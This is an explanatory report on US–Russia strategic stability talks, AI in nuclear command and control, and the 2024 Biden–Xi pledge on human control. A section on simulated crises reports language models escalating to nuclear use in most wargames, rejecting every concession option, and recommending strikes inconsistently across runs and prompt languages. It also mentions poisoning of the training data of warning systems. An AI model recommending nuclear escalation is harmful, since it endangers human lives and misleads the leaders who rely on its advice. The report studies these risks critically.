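# Strategic stability dialogues as a forum for talks on AI and nuclear risk

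## What a strategic stability dialogue is and how the US–Russia talks worked

A strategic stability dialogue (SSD) is a regular series of government talks in which nuclear rivals discuss their doctrine, their forces and the technologies that could make war or an arms race between them more likely. The talks need not produce a treaty. The main example is the dialogue between the United States and Russia, whose officials met from 2017 to 2020 and again from July 2021 until shortly before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Those meetings are also the main precedent for proposed talks on AI and nuclear weapons, particularly between the United States and China.

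Strategic stability is a condition in which neither rival has a strong incentive to strike first in a crisis or to race for more weapons. Tomero (2021), a former Pentagon official for nuclear and missile defense policy, splits it into two parts in *US-Russia Strategic Stability Dialogue*. Crisis stability holds when neither side has an incentive to escalate a crisis and the risk of miscalculation is low. Arms-race stability holds when neither side has an incentive to seek primacy, whatever new technology emerges.

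Fear of being struck first can itself become a reason to attack. Suppose two countries each keep 100 missiles in fixed silos, with ten warheads on each missile, and two warheads are enough to destroy a silo. Either country could destroy the other's whole force with 20 missiles and keep 80. Even if neither government wants a war, each knows that waiting could mean losing all its missiles, and that the other faces the same risk, so each has a reason to strike first. If each missile carried only one warhead, an attacker that fired all 100 would destroy 50 silos, have no missiles left and face 50 in reply. Striking first would no longer give either country an advantage, even if relations between them had not improved.

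An arms race can start from the same numbers. If one country builds interceptors that could stop 50 missiles, its rival can no longer count on retaliating with the 50 that survive a first strike. The rival then builds more missiles, which gives the first country a reason to build more missiles and interceptors.

The nearest thing to an official definition, the *Soviet-United States Joint Statement* (1990), held by the George H.W. Bush Presidential Library, follows this logic closely. It sets out how the two governments planned to secure strategic stability, without defining the term outright. They would seek agreements that "improve survivability, remove incentives for a nuclear first strike" and put offensive and defensive weapons in an appropriate relationship. They wanted fewer warheads on each missile and more forces able to survive an attack. They also agreed to take account of new technologies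 and to guard against nuclear war starting through accident, miscalculation or "unexpected technological breakthrough".

The term was later used more loosely. In the *Russia-United States Joint Statement on Principles of Strategic Stability* (2000), the two presidents called the capability for deterrence a key aspect of stability. Romashkina (2022), of the Moscow research institute IMEMO, writes in *Impact of ICT on the Level of Strategic Stability* that the two countries had no common understanding of the term by the time the 2021 talks began. She attributes this to more than 20 years without constructive dialogue on the subject. The disagreement matters because the definition of strategic stability determines what belongs on the agenda.

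### The parts of the format

A dialogue of this kind starts with a mandate from the leaders. Presidents Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin gave theirs at a summit in Geneva on 16 June 2021, in the three-paragraph *U.S.-Russia Presidential Joint Statement on Strategic Stability* (White House, 2021). They repeated the principle that Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had endorsed in 1985, that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They also promised a "deliberate and robust" dialogue to lay the groundwork for future arms control and risk reduction measures, but they set no deadline and listed no weapons.

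Delegations from several agencies then carry out the mandate. In 2021, Deputy Secretary of State Wendy Sherman led the American delegation and Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov led the Russian one. Reif and Bugos (2021) reported in *U.S., Russia Expected to Continue Stability Talks* that Sherman's team drew on the National Security Council and the Departments of State, Defense and Energy. This breadth is useful because diplomats alone can't explain why their country is building a particular missile or say what information about warheads it could safely share.

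The full delegations meet in plenary sessions, where they compare threats and priorities and decide what to hand to experts. The experts meet in working groups, both during and between plenaries. In *U.S.-Russia Strategic Stability Dialogue*, Rojansky, then director of the Kennan Institute in Washington, saw an advantage in this division because the groups can move at different speeds. One group might fairly quickly clarify each side's position on warhead counting rules, or on protecting command and control systems, while another was still arguing over missile defense.

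In the most modest strategic stability dialogues, each side explains its doctrine or a deployment that worries the other. The two sides may go on to confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps, such as notifications, that reduce misreading without limiting weapons. The most ambitious dialogues prepare the way for a treaty. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Arms Control After the Biden-Putin Summit* (2021) listed emerging technologies, operational practices and doctrinal statements as topics the talks could cover besides arms limits. Rose Gottemoeller, the chief US negotiator of the last US–Russian arms treaty, wanted "a good discussion rather than a treaty", as quoted in Reif and Bugos's *U.S., Russia Agree to Strategic Stability Dialogue* (2021).

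Officials in a strategic stability dialogue can discuss a weapon that neither government is ready to limit. Treaty negotiators, by contrast, work on a text with definitions, numerical limits and verification rules, and in the United States two-thirds of the Senate must then approve it. Officials hold a dialogue in ordinary times, unlike a crisis hotline, which leaders use when something has already gone wrong. The dialogue gives each side some idea of how the other will interpret an alarming event.

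### The US–Russia talks, 2017–2022

The first Trump administration held several rounds of talks with Russia between September 2017 and August 2020. In June 2020 the two sides set up three working groups, on nuclear warheads and doctrine, on verification and on space systems, which met the following month. The most pressing issue was New START, the 2010 treaty that capped each country at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed delivery vehicles and heavy bombers. It was due to expire in February 2021. The two governments discussed extending it for a year and freezing warhead numbers for that year. According to Bugos (2021), in *U.S., Russia Establish Strategic Stability Groups*, the Trump administration wanted detailed definitions and verification for the freeze, and the Russian government rejected the package. Biden and Putin then extended the treaty by five years through an exchange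 of letters, two days before it would have expired.

The renewed dialogue opened in Geneva on 28 July 2021. The delegations discussed threat perceptions, the prospects for arms control and the format of later sessions. Ryabkov said afterward that there were "significant differences on key issues" but also some points of convergence. The delegations met again on 30 September. In a joint statement published that day by the Russian news agency TASS, they agreed to form two expert working groups. One would discuss the principles and goals of future arms control, and the other would discuss "capabilities and actions with strategic effects". Bugos expected the first group to outline what could follow New START and thought the second might cover hypersonic weapons, long-range conventional missiles and tactical nuclear weapons.

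A third plenary was to follow once the groups had met. The Biden administration had hoped to hold it by the end of 2021, but in early December Secretary of State Antony Blinken said it had slipped to early 2022. Russian officials were in no hurry and expected better talks after the administration had finished its Nuclear Posture Review, which sets out US nuclear policy. Ryabkov called the American ideas "immature at this stage".

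By then Russian troops were gathering on Ukraine's border, and the dispute over European security had entered the dialogue. On 10 December Ryabkov said the talks should cover a halt to NATO's eastward expansion as one of the "actions with strategic effects", a phrase from the title of one of the working groups. Five days later he handed an American diplomat two draft agreements, one with the United States and one with NATO. The Arms Control Association, a Washington research and advocacy group, reported that month that the draft with the United States would have barred both countries from deploying nuclear weapons outside their own territory and from placing ground-launched intermediate-range missiles where they could reach the other. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, was willing to talk on the basis of this draft, but NATO officials rejected the one with the alliance.

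The two sides met once more in January 2022, in an extraordinary session rather than the regular plenary they had planned. Russia invaded Ukraine the next month, and the US government broke off the dialogue, eight months after the summit. The two sides had met three times, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

### What each side wanted to discuss, and whether AI was included

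The American agenda was mostly nuclear. In September 2021, Under Secretary of State Bonnie Jenkins said the United States wanted to limit new kinds of intercontinental delivery systems, keep the New START limits after 2026, and extend arms control to all nuclear warheads, including the tactical ones that no treaty had limited. The administration also wanted to bring China into arms control.

Russian officials asked for a new "security equation" covering every weapon that affects strategic stability, whether nuclear or conventional, offensive or defensive. Their priority was US missile defenses, followed by long-range conventional weapons and weapons in space. If China was to join, they wanted Britain and France to join too. They refused to discuss Russia's tactical nuclear weapons until the United States withdrew its own from Europe. When the Russian delegation raised missile defense in July,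 the Americans replied that the systems were meant to counter Iran and North Korea.

The official texts barely mention technology. Neither the June mandate nor the titles of the two working groups formed in September name a specific one. At the summit, Biden mentioned new weapons that "reduce the times of response" but gave no examples. Space had its own working group in 2020, and Tomero lists space and cyber technologies among the regular subjects of the 2021 dialogue. The two countries' security councils also ran their own channel on cyber issues. Romashkina treats those consultations as part of the wider dialogue, while Rojansky treats them as a separate one that overlapped with it, chiefly on cyberattacks against nuclear command and control. Romashkina hoped both states would commit politically to giving up cyberattacks on each other's strategic control systems. The Russian foreign ministry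 thought it too early to discuss anything binding.

The evidence that the talks addressed AI is thin. After the July plenary, a senior State Department official, speaking anonymously, told reporters that the two sides had touched on space and on the strategic implications of AI and cyberspace policy, according to Reif and Bugos. The Inquirer's news report of the same meeting, *U.S., Russia hold nuclear talks in Geneva after summit push*, quotes an American official only on "new emerging technologies". AI-controlled weapons are the report's own example of what that phrase might cover. NATO's secretary-general, Jens Stoltenberg, publicly called that September for arms control to cover AI and autonomous platforms, but NATO was not a party to the talks. It seems that AI came up but that neither government made it a named item of work. The strategic effects group could have taken it on later,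 but the talks ended before it was clear whether it would.

### What the talks achieved

The talks achieved almost nothing in the way of agreements. The Trump-era rounds produced none, and the Biden-era rounds produced two working groups and a clearer list of disagreements. Biden had said at the summit that "we'll find out" within six months to a year whether the dialogue mattered, and Russia invaded Ukraine within that period.

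Supporters had argued that the talks were a first stage that would lead to arms control. Tomero pointed out that over six decades, negotiations had limited and then reduced the Soviet and Russian arsenal, which greatly benefited US defense. The Deep Cuts Commission's *How the U.S.-Russian Strategic Stability Dialogue Can and Must Make Progress*, a statement by 21 American, Russian and European experts, gave top priority to a successor to New START and urged both sides to move fast. The supporters' case depends on the dialogue eventually becoming a negotiation, and in December 2021 it was still unclear whether the Biden administration had a plan for that.

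In *Five Agenda Items for the Next U.S.–Russia Strategic Stability Dialogue*, Peter Brookes (2021) of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, advised low expectations. He warned that the Kremlin would exploit the administration's wish for a foreign policy success after the withdrawal from Afghanistan. He still favored substantive talks for the sake of predictability and communication, but he wanted missile defense excluded, arguing that the planned improvements were modest and could not threaten Russia's deterrent. However, missile defense was the topic Russian officials most wanted to discuss, and without it they had little reason to make concessions on the tactical weapons that Brookes wanted limited.

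The 2021 talks achieved as little as expected, but war cut them short after two regular plenaries, too few to show whether they could have prepared a treaty. The earlier rounds are probably a better test. Officials met on and off for three years without agreeing to extend a treaty that both countries already had, and a new president then extended it by letter within two weeks of taking office. That suggests the earlier rounds failed for lack of political will at the top, which expert meetings could not have supplied.

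The joint declaration on nuclear war is harder to judge. The Congressional Research Service reported that some experts expected it to help nonproliferation by lowering the perceived value of nuclear weapons, while others feared it could weaken deterrence of large conventional attacks or cyberattacks. China, France and the United Kingdom joined the United States and Russia in affirming it in January 2022, seven weeks before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

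### After New START

New START expired on 5 February 2026 without a replacement, leaving the United States and Russia with no bilateral limit on strategic offensive arms for the first time in decades. In *(Just Like) New START is Over*, the American arms control specialists Lewis and Stein (2026) mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the governments discussed the outlines of a new agreement. That period ended in August, when the Russian business daily Kommersant reported in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) that the Russian government had offered to keep the treaty's main limits. US officials had said they wanted a better agreement that included China, and no dialogue was under way.

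Russian officials have since given mixed signals. On 20 October 2026 the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that the two countries urgently needed to resume their strategic stability dialogue, according to the state news agency RIA Novosti (*Песков*, 2026). That afternoon Ryabkov, still deputy foreign minister, said that he saw no basis for resuming it. He said that contact on arms control was limited to occasional meetings of senior officials on the sidelines of bodies such as the Conference on Disarmament and the UN General Assembly, according to *В МИД не видят возможности для возобновления диалога с США о стратстабильности* (Mironov, 2026).

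On 19 November the presidents of the United States, Russia and China announced a three-way dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. A day later, Ryabkov told reporters that the leaders' meeting might become a starting point, but that there were no grounds to expect a formal arms control dialogue, either with the United States alone or among the three countries (RIA Novosti, *Рябков оценил возможность возобновления диалога по ядерным вооружениям*, 2026).

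## How AI in nuclear command and control could make a crisis worse

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the chain of sensors, networks, procedures and people through which leaders detect an attack, decide how to respond and give orders to nuclear forces. Any government talks on AI and nuclear risk would largely be about this chain. The United States is replacing parts of its NC3. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) mentions an estimate that it includes 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space.

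AI could do harm well before a launch decision, by shaping what leaders believe is happening. Public discussion tends to start with an algorithm that launches missiles on its own, but Perry World House (2026), a research center at the University of Pennsylvania, points out that governments have found this scenario relatively easy to disavow.

### From sensor to missile

Nuclear command and control begins with early-warning sensors. Infrared satellites detect the heat of a launch, and ground radars pick up missiles in flight. AI could help tell a missile from a civilian rocket or reflected sunlight. But a system trained on familiar launches may misread an unfamiliar one, or an adversary may feed it false data. The United States already uses simpler forms of AI in its early-warning sensors, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration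 into Nuclear Weapons Command*. Yuan (2026) writes in *China and AI-Military Integration* that information about AI in China's nuclear forces is hard to find. The Russian government also publishes little about AI in its nuclear forces.

Command centers then combine satellite and radar tracks with intelligence reports into one picture. China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), is working on AI for this task across its forces, though it is unclear how far that work extends to its nuclear forces. Experts at workshops reported by the Federation of American Scientists (2025) said that AI was already part of some nuclear command systems, mainly in early warning and signals processing. A combined picture can hide where its parts came from. If two entries rest on the same faulty satellite reading, an officer may mistake them for independent confirmations.

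Next, officers assess whether the picture shows an attack, how large it is and where it is heading. US doctrine calls for warning that is "unambiguous, reliable, accurate, timely", as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*. AI could attach a probability to each possible explanation. But nobody has recorded a large nuclear attack, so developers would have to train such a system on tests and simulations, and they couldn't check its accuracy against a real attack. There is no public evidence that the United States, China or Russia leaves this judgment to AI.

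Advisers then brief the leader and set out the options. AI could draft the briefing or predict how the rival would respond to each move. The Federation of American Scientists thinks the United States may extend AI to decision-support tools as confidence in it grows. The PLA is developing such tools, and Chinese military writers also want to use AI to simulate war games. These tools might omit a sensible option or present a weak guess as reliable, and the leader might not have time to discover the error.

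Authorization comes next. In the United States only the president can order nuclear use, and AI could at most help verify that an order is genuine. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) notes that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, including the United States, China and Russia, have said in some form that humans will keep control of this decision. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the principle together in 2024. The best-known automated system in this part of the chain is Perimeter, often called Dead Hand, which Russia inherited from the Soviet Union. The Soviets built it to pass on launch orders if an attack had killed the leadership. By most accounts it leaves the final step to officers in a bunker, and its design predates modern AI. Human control could still become a formality if a leader approved whatever a machine recommended.

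The orders must then reach the forces. AI could route them around jammed or damaged links. US Air Force and Space Force officers quoted in The War Zone's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* hope it will make transmission faster and more secure, but insist that a machine alone will never decide to use nuclear weapons. The PLA is working on AI for electronic warfare, including interference with communications. A submarine or missile crew that loses contact with headquarters can't easily tell a technical fault from the start of a war.

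In the last step, delivery, AI can help schedule maintenance, which one workshop presenter rated as low-risk, or steer an uncrewed vehicle. American nuclear bombers still fly with crews. Chinese analysts study how other powers might give missile launchers more autonomy. Russia has gone furthest in public with Poseidon, an uncrewed, nuclear-powered torpedo that Vladimir Putin announced in 2018 and that is meant to carry a nuclear warhead across an ocean. Once such a weapon was out of contact, nobody could correct its course or call it back.

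### False or manipulated warning

Warning systems gave false alarms long before AI. On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, doubted that anyone would start a nuclear war with five missiles and reported a malfunction. The satellites had detected sunlight reflected from clouds.

An illustrative calculation shows why he was right to doubt a single alarm. Suppose the chance of a real attack is 1 in 1,000, and a warning system detects 99% of attacks but also gives a false alarm in 1% of cases with no attack. In 100,000 cases, there would be 100 attacks, which would set off 99 alarms. The other 99,900 cases would set off 999 false alarms. Only 99 of the 1,098 alarms would be real, so an alarm would mean about a 9% chance of attack.

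A second system with the same rates, whose errors were independent of the first system's, would confirm 98 of the 99 real alarms but only about 10 of the 999 false ones. If both systems gave an alarm, the chance of an attack would be about 91%. This is why satellite alarms are checked against radar, which works on a different physical principle.

Most of that gain disappears if the two systems share a flaw. If the same reflection, or the same gap in the training data, fooled both every time, the chance of attack would still be about 9% after the second alarm. Even if the shared flaw caused only half of each system's false alarms, two alarms would mean only about a 16% chance of attack. Two AI tools trained on the same simulated launches could easily share a flaw, and officers might still treat them as independent.

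The probability of an attack after an alarm also depends on how likely officers thought an attack was beforehand. If they put the chance at 1 in 20 during a severe crisis, one alarm from the same system would raise it to about 84%. A false alarm is therefore most dangerous during a crisis, which is also the best time for someone to cause one deliberately. Yuan reports a concern among Chinese analysts that an opponent or a third party could contaminate training data so that a system misclassifies what it detects.

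### Less time and too much trust in machines

An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and detection and assessment use up part of that time. AI could shorten those steps and leave the leader more time to decide. But if each side expects the other to decide faster, both may feel they have to hurry. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, warn that current systems could speed up escalation, amplify the blind spots in human judgment and overwhelm leaders with information. The presenters at the Federation of American Scientists' workshops worried more about AI output meant to support a rapid decision, with no chance to check it, than about output people had time to check.

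People who take advice from a machine can err through automation bias, the tendency to accept its output despite evidence against it, or algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject its output even when it is right. Petrov was right to distrust a machine, but in March 2003 the crew of an American Patriot battery wrongly trusted theirs. It identified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile, and they fired, killing both airmen. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares the two tendencies at the US Military Academy and among the general public, which is useful because we may learn little about officers from surveys of civilians. Experience may not cure automation bias, because an officer who has seen a system be right many times has good reason to trust it when it is wrong.

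A government might even see an advantage in giving up some control. Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) cites experimental work by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because they reduce human control. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) discusses how AI could make nuclear threats more effective. An automated threat may be easier to believe because the leader can't back down, but for the same reason nobody could stop it from being carried out after a false alarm.

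### Attacks on shared systems

Nuclear and conventional forces often share satellites, networks or sensors, an overlap called entanglement, so an attack on one can threaten the other. The American AEHF satellites, for example, carry communications for both kinds of force, according to the Congressional Research Service. In a war over Taiwan, China might jam them to disrupt American ships and aircraft. Officers in Washington would see that they were losing a link to their nuclear forces and might conclude that a nuclear attack was coming.

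Yuan writes that such a misreading could push a government toward launching on warning, before it lost the ability to launch. The scenario above isn't far-fetched, since Yuan also writes that Chinese thinking on entanglement includes weighing the benefits and risks of striking dual-use American space systems early in a regional conflict.

A cyberattack can be harder to interpret than a strike on a satellite, because an intruder who is only spying may look the same as one preparing sabotage. Jiang (2025), in *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*, expects trouble from attacks of unclear origin on satellites or ground stations, especially as China and the United States regularly accuse each other of hacking. Jiang also says China's strategic community worries about American "left-of-launch" operations, which aim to disable missiles before launch.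 AI agents that can carry out cyberattacks would add to these fears, because they could make intrusions more frequent and leave defenders less time to work out who was responsible.

### Finding hidden missiles and submarines

AI could also make a crisis worse without being part of any country's command system. Nuclear powers put missiles on trucks and submarines to make them hard for a rival to find and destroy. AI can search satellite images and sonar recordings for faint traces of these trucks and submarines. If a rival could find most of a country's mobile missiles, they would be as exposed as missiles in fixed silos, and the country would have the same reason to strike first.

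This is a central worry among the Chinese analysts Yuan reviews. They fear that American surveillance could locate China's launchers on land and at sea, and that accurate conventional weapons could then destroy them. The concern also applies to American forces. Yuan quotes a study which found that China had placed advanced sensors in the oceans and in space, with the eventual goal of tracking American submarines around the world.

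A country may build more missiles or put them on higher alert merely because it suspects that its forces are exposed, since neither side can inspect the other's software. But states can harden, hide and duplicate their forces, and deceive the sensors that look for them. According to Yuan, this is why Chinese experts remain generally confident that strategic stability can survive. They see a risk that AI will erode deterrence, but they don't expect it to make a disarming strike easy any time soon.

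### How AI could make a crisis safer

Better software could reduce the errors described above. Agahi (2026) notes in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that early-warning systems are already partly automated and that AI could improve how they process, verify and present information. In the earlier example, cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise the chance that an alarm signals a real attack from 9% to about 50%. Earlier detection could also give a leader more time to consult advisers or call the other side.

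Jiang reports that Chinese strategists see similar benefits, including better awareness and a command system that holds up better under attack. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) revisit their 2024 argument that AI in the nuclear chain of command brings opportunities and risks.

The case for AI is most convincing in sensing and network defense, where engineers can test a tool against recorded launches and known attacks. It is weaker for advising a leader during a crisis, because there is little to test that advice against. Extra time to decide would also help only if leaders used it to think. Jiang writes that some Chinese experts would ease the time pressure with a policy of no first use of nuclear weapons, which would make command systems simpler. A government confident that its forces can survive an attack doesn't have to act on a warning before the first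 warhead lands, whether or not its warning system uses AI.

Militaries absorb new technology slowly, as Perry World House points out, so there may be years in which to set rules. But the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* warns that integration is already under way without the safety frameworks to manage it.

### Language models in simulated crises

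Researchers have put language models into invented crises to study how AI advice might go wrong. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues used them in wargames among fictional countries. Most of the models escalated, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

In Payne's 2026 experiment, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war.

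At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. Full strategic nuclear war happened three times, once by deliberate choice and twice because the game's simulated accidents pushed GPT-5.2's action to the top of the scale. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions. Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a deadline. Payne cautions that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so their effect can't be fully separated from that of the scenarios' other features.

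The design encouraged escalation. The side that took the more extreme action generally gained territory, and the gravest nuclear threats counted in full only after someone had used a nuclear weapon. In one scenario, the models were told that whoever struck first would probably survive and that hesitation meant annihilation. Jiang says models tended to choose nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated crises, but the figure is the share of games in which such a weapon was used at least once. It doesn't measure how often a model would recommend one when asked a single question.

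Jensen and colleagues, at the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, tested eight AI models with single questions. They used 151 scenarios, half of them about escalation, and varied the country and the wording. They put each prompt to each model five times and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose nuclear use less than 2% of the time, but the models chose nuclear threats in 8% to 22% of answers.

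Part of the gap from Payne's result comes from the number of decisions in each of his games. The games averaged about 16 turns, with two decisions per turn. If each decision carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, almost half of such games would include it. The rest of the gap probably comes from the incentives in his game and the way each crisis built on earlier moves, although the two studies also used different models.

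The answers that Jensen and colleagues collected also varied from run to run. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts, and on 24% of them the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Models chose nuclear threats or use in 31% of answers when advising North Korea, compared with 10% when advising the United States. Some of this gap may reflect real differences in doctrine rather than bias.

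*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) found that the language of the prompt could change whether a model launched a nuclear strike. Nine models advised a nuclear-armed country whose opponent could not retaliate, in a game where launching guaranteed victory. When neither side was ahead, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93% of runs in English and 17% in Japanese. Five other models launched in most runs whatever the language. When Claude Sonnet's side was already winning, telling it to write out its analysis in English raised its launch rate from 40% to 93%. Launching had no military downside in the game, so these rates don't predict what models would do in a real crisis, but the variation between near-identical prompts is still striking.

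None of these experiments can show how likely AI is to cause a nuclear war. They tested general-purpose models on written scenarios, without the sensors, procedures and officers of a real command system, and newer models have since replaced those tested. Jensen and colleagues also had no human answers to the same questions for comparison. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in an earlier US–China wargame and found that the models could be more aggressive, but that game had no nuclear options.

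The experiments are more useful as a warning about testing, because a model that looks restrained in one trial may recommend escalation in a second run or after a small change in wording. A military that wanted to use one for advice would have to test the exact system its officers would use, many times and under time pressure, with those officers taking part.

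## The 2024 Biden–Xi statement on human control and what it covers

On 16 November 2024, at a meeting in Lima, Peru, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. This one-sentence affirmation is the clearest agreement American and Chinese leaders have reached on AI and nuclear weapons.

### How the two governments got there

The United States, Britain and France had already promised to keep humans in control of their nuclear weapons. Britain's defence AI strategy, published in June 2022, committed the government to keeping its nuclear weapons under human political control. All three countries then made a joint commitment in a paper for that summer's review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the Biden administration included it in its Nuclear Posture Review in October. The State Department also wrote the principle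 into the first version of a declaration on military AI in February 2023, but dropped it from the version that other governments joined that November.

American and Chinese arms control officials met in Washington on 6 November 2023. Nine days later Biden and Xi met at Woodside, California. On AI, they agreed only to hold talks, although the South China Morning Post had reported beforehand that they would promise to keep it out of nuclear weapons.

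The arms control talks soon stalled. US officials wanted to discuss crisis communications, tensions in space and advance notice of missile tests. According to Asia Financial, a State Department spokesperson said the Chinese government had declined a second meeting and had not responded substantively to these ideas. In February 2024, China had urged the largest nuclear powers to negotiate a no-first-use treaty with each other first.

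On 2 May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department arms control official, said the United States had made a "clear and strong commitment" to human control and "would welcome a similar statement by China and the Russian Federation". American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May but issued no joint statement. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American technology restrictions. On 17 July the Chinese foreign ministry announced that it was suspending arms control talks because of US arms sales to Taiwan. Those talks had already been halted for eight months, with no second meeting, so the ministry was mainly giving a public reason for the halt.

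At a summit in Seoul in September 2024, about 60 governments, but not China's, endorsed a document on military AI that included a passage on human control of nuclear weapons. Two months later, Xi affirmed the principle of human control in Lima. When a reporter asked what had changed, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said, "We did not have this agreement at Woodside. We had this agreement today" (Sullivan, 2024, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting*). He would not explain the change and referred questions about the Chinese government's reasoning to that government.

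### The Lima texts

Each government published its own account of the meeting, and Biden and Xi did not sign a joint document. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), both men affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also stressed the need to weigh the risks of military AI and to develop it prudently and responsibly.

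The first Chinese account, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), contains the same thirteen words on nuclear weapons, introduced by "stressed" rather than "affirmed", a minor difference. It has no sentence on military AI, but a fuller version that the ministry's spokesperson published a few hours later, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), has both points in nearly the American wording. The governments therefore agreed on both points on paper, and the omission from the first account need not mean that China refused to go beyond nuclear weapons. The matching language also suggests that officials had settled the nuclear sentence in advance.

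None of the three versions of that sentence mentions AI. The sentences around it connect it to AI, as does Sullivan, who described it as a statement about AI and nuclear doctrine. Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2024) gave the natural reading in their headline, *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons*. Taken alone, however, the sentence would apply equally to a launch system built with 1970s electronics and no AI.

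Sullivan said he did not believe there was an imminent risk of anyone handing control of nuclear weapons to AI. He was worried about a long-term risk that two nuclear powers with advanced AI would be unable to reach "a meeting of the minds on basically anything" in these fields. He called human control a straightforward proposition and a good place to start. He also distinguished it from arms control. In his account, arms control concerns how many weapons a country has and where it deploys them, while risk reduction is about avoiding mistakes and miscalculation.

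### "Human control", "decision" and "use"

The Lima sentence doesn't define *human control*. At a minimum, the term means that a person has to approve a launch. A stricter reading would also require that person to understand the evidence, have time to question it and be free to refuse. The sentence also doesn't specify who must have control, so a government that delegated launch authority to a field commander or a small group of officers could still claim that humans were in control.

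A *decision* could mean the moment when a leader chooses, or the whole process that leads up to it. On the narrow reading, AI could detect the attack, estimate its size, rank the possible responses and draft the briefing, as long as a person made the final choice. The broad reading would bring most of the command chain under the pledge. The timing of a decision is also unclear, because a leader might approve a rule in peacetime that would set off a launch months later, and then claim to have made the decision personally.

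*Use* most naturally means firing or detonating a nuclear weapon. The word cannot easily be read to include putting forces on alert, moving missile launchers out of their bases or threatening to attack. A rival could see any of these as preparation for a strike, so an AI system that raised the alert level by itself would make a crisis more dangerous without violating the wording of the pledge.

The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review is much broader than the Biden–Xi statement. In it, the Biden administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" for "all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decisions to start or end nuclear use. "Informing" includes warning and advice, and "executing" includes the transmission of orders and the launch itself. However, the review applied only to American forces, and being "in the loop" may require less of a person than being in control. In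 December 2024, Biden signed a defense policy law with a related principle, that carrying out a president's nuclear orders should require positive human action.

### Three test cases

In the earlier example, a single alarm meant about a 9% chance of a real attack. Suppose an AI warning system wrongly reported 90% and the president ordered a launch. A person would have made the decision, which would satisfy the Lima sentence. Under the Nuclear Posture Review, a person should also have taken part in producing the warning, because it informed the decision. That would help if an officer had the time and independent data to challenge the figure, but an officer who simply passed it on would also count as being in the loop.

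An uncrewed vehicle carrying a nuclear weapon, such as Russia's Poseidon torpedo, is harder to judge. If a leader orders it to attack a particular port, a person has decided on nuclear use, even if nobody can recall the vehicle afterward. A ballistic missile can't be recalled either, but it arrives in about half an hour. A torpedo traveling 8,000 kilometers at 100 kilometers an hour would take more than three days, and the war might be over before it arrived. The Lima sentence doesn't require that a leader be able to call off an attack after ordering it.

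A vehicle that waited at sea and chose when to attack would break the pledge on any sensible reading. The case is less clear if the vehicle were programmed to attack after 48 hours without contact, because its government could argue that a leader had made the decision in advance by approving that rule. If the other government accepted this argument, the pledge would rule out almost nothing, since somebody approves the rules of every automated weapon. The posture review's wording is stronger because it also requires a person to be involved in executing the order.

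The pledge doesn't cover an AI cyber operation that disables a rival's command network, because the operation doesn't use a nuclear weapon. Such an attack could still weaken human control over the rival's arsenal by cutting its leader off from the missile crews. The Lima sentence and the posture review both concern how a country governs its own weapons, and neither contains a promise not to interfere with the other side's controls. Only the sentence on military AI comes close to addressing such an attack, and prudence is too vague a standard to stop a cyber command from carrying it out.

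### Is the pledge worth anything?

The pledge can be criticized for requiring little of either government. By Sullivan's own account, nobody was about to do what it excludes, and leaders have their own reasons to keep the power to start a nuclear war. The pledge is also vague, as the three cases show, since it leaves out the most likely ways for AI to contribute to a disaster.

Human control is also hard to verify. Inspectors can count missile silos, but neither government will let the other inspect its nuclear command software. Even if one did, the inspection might prove little, because a software update the following week could remove the step that requires an officer's approval.

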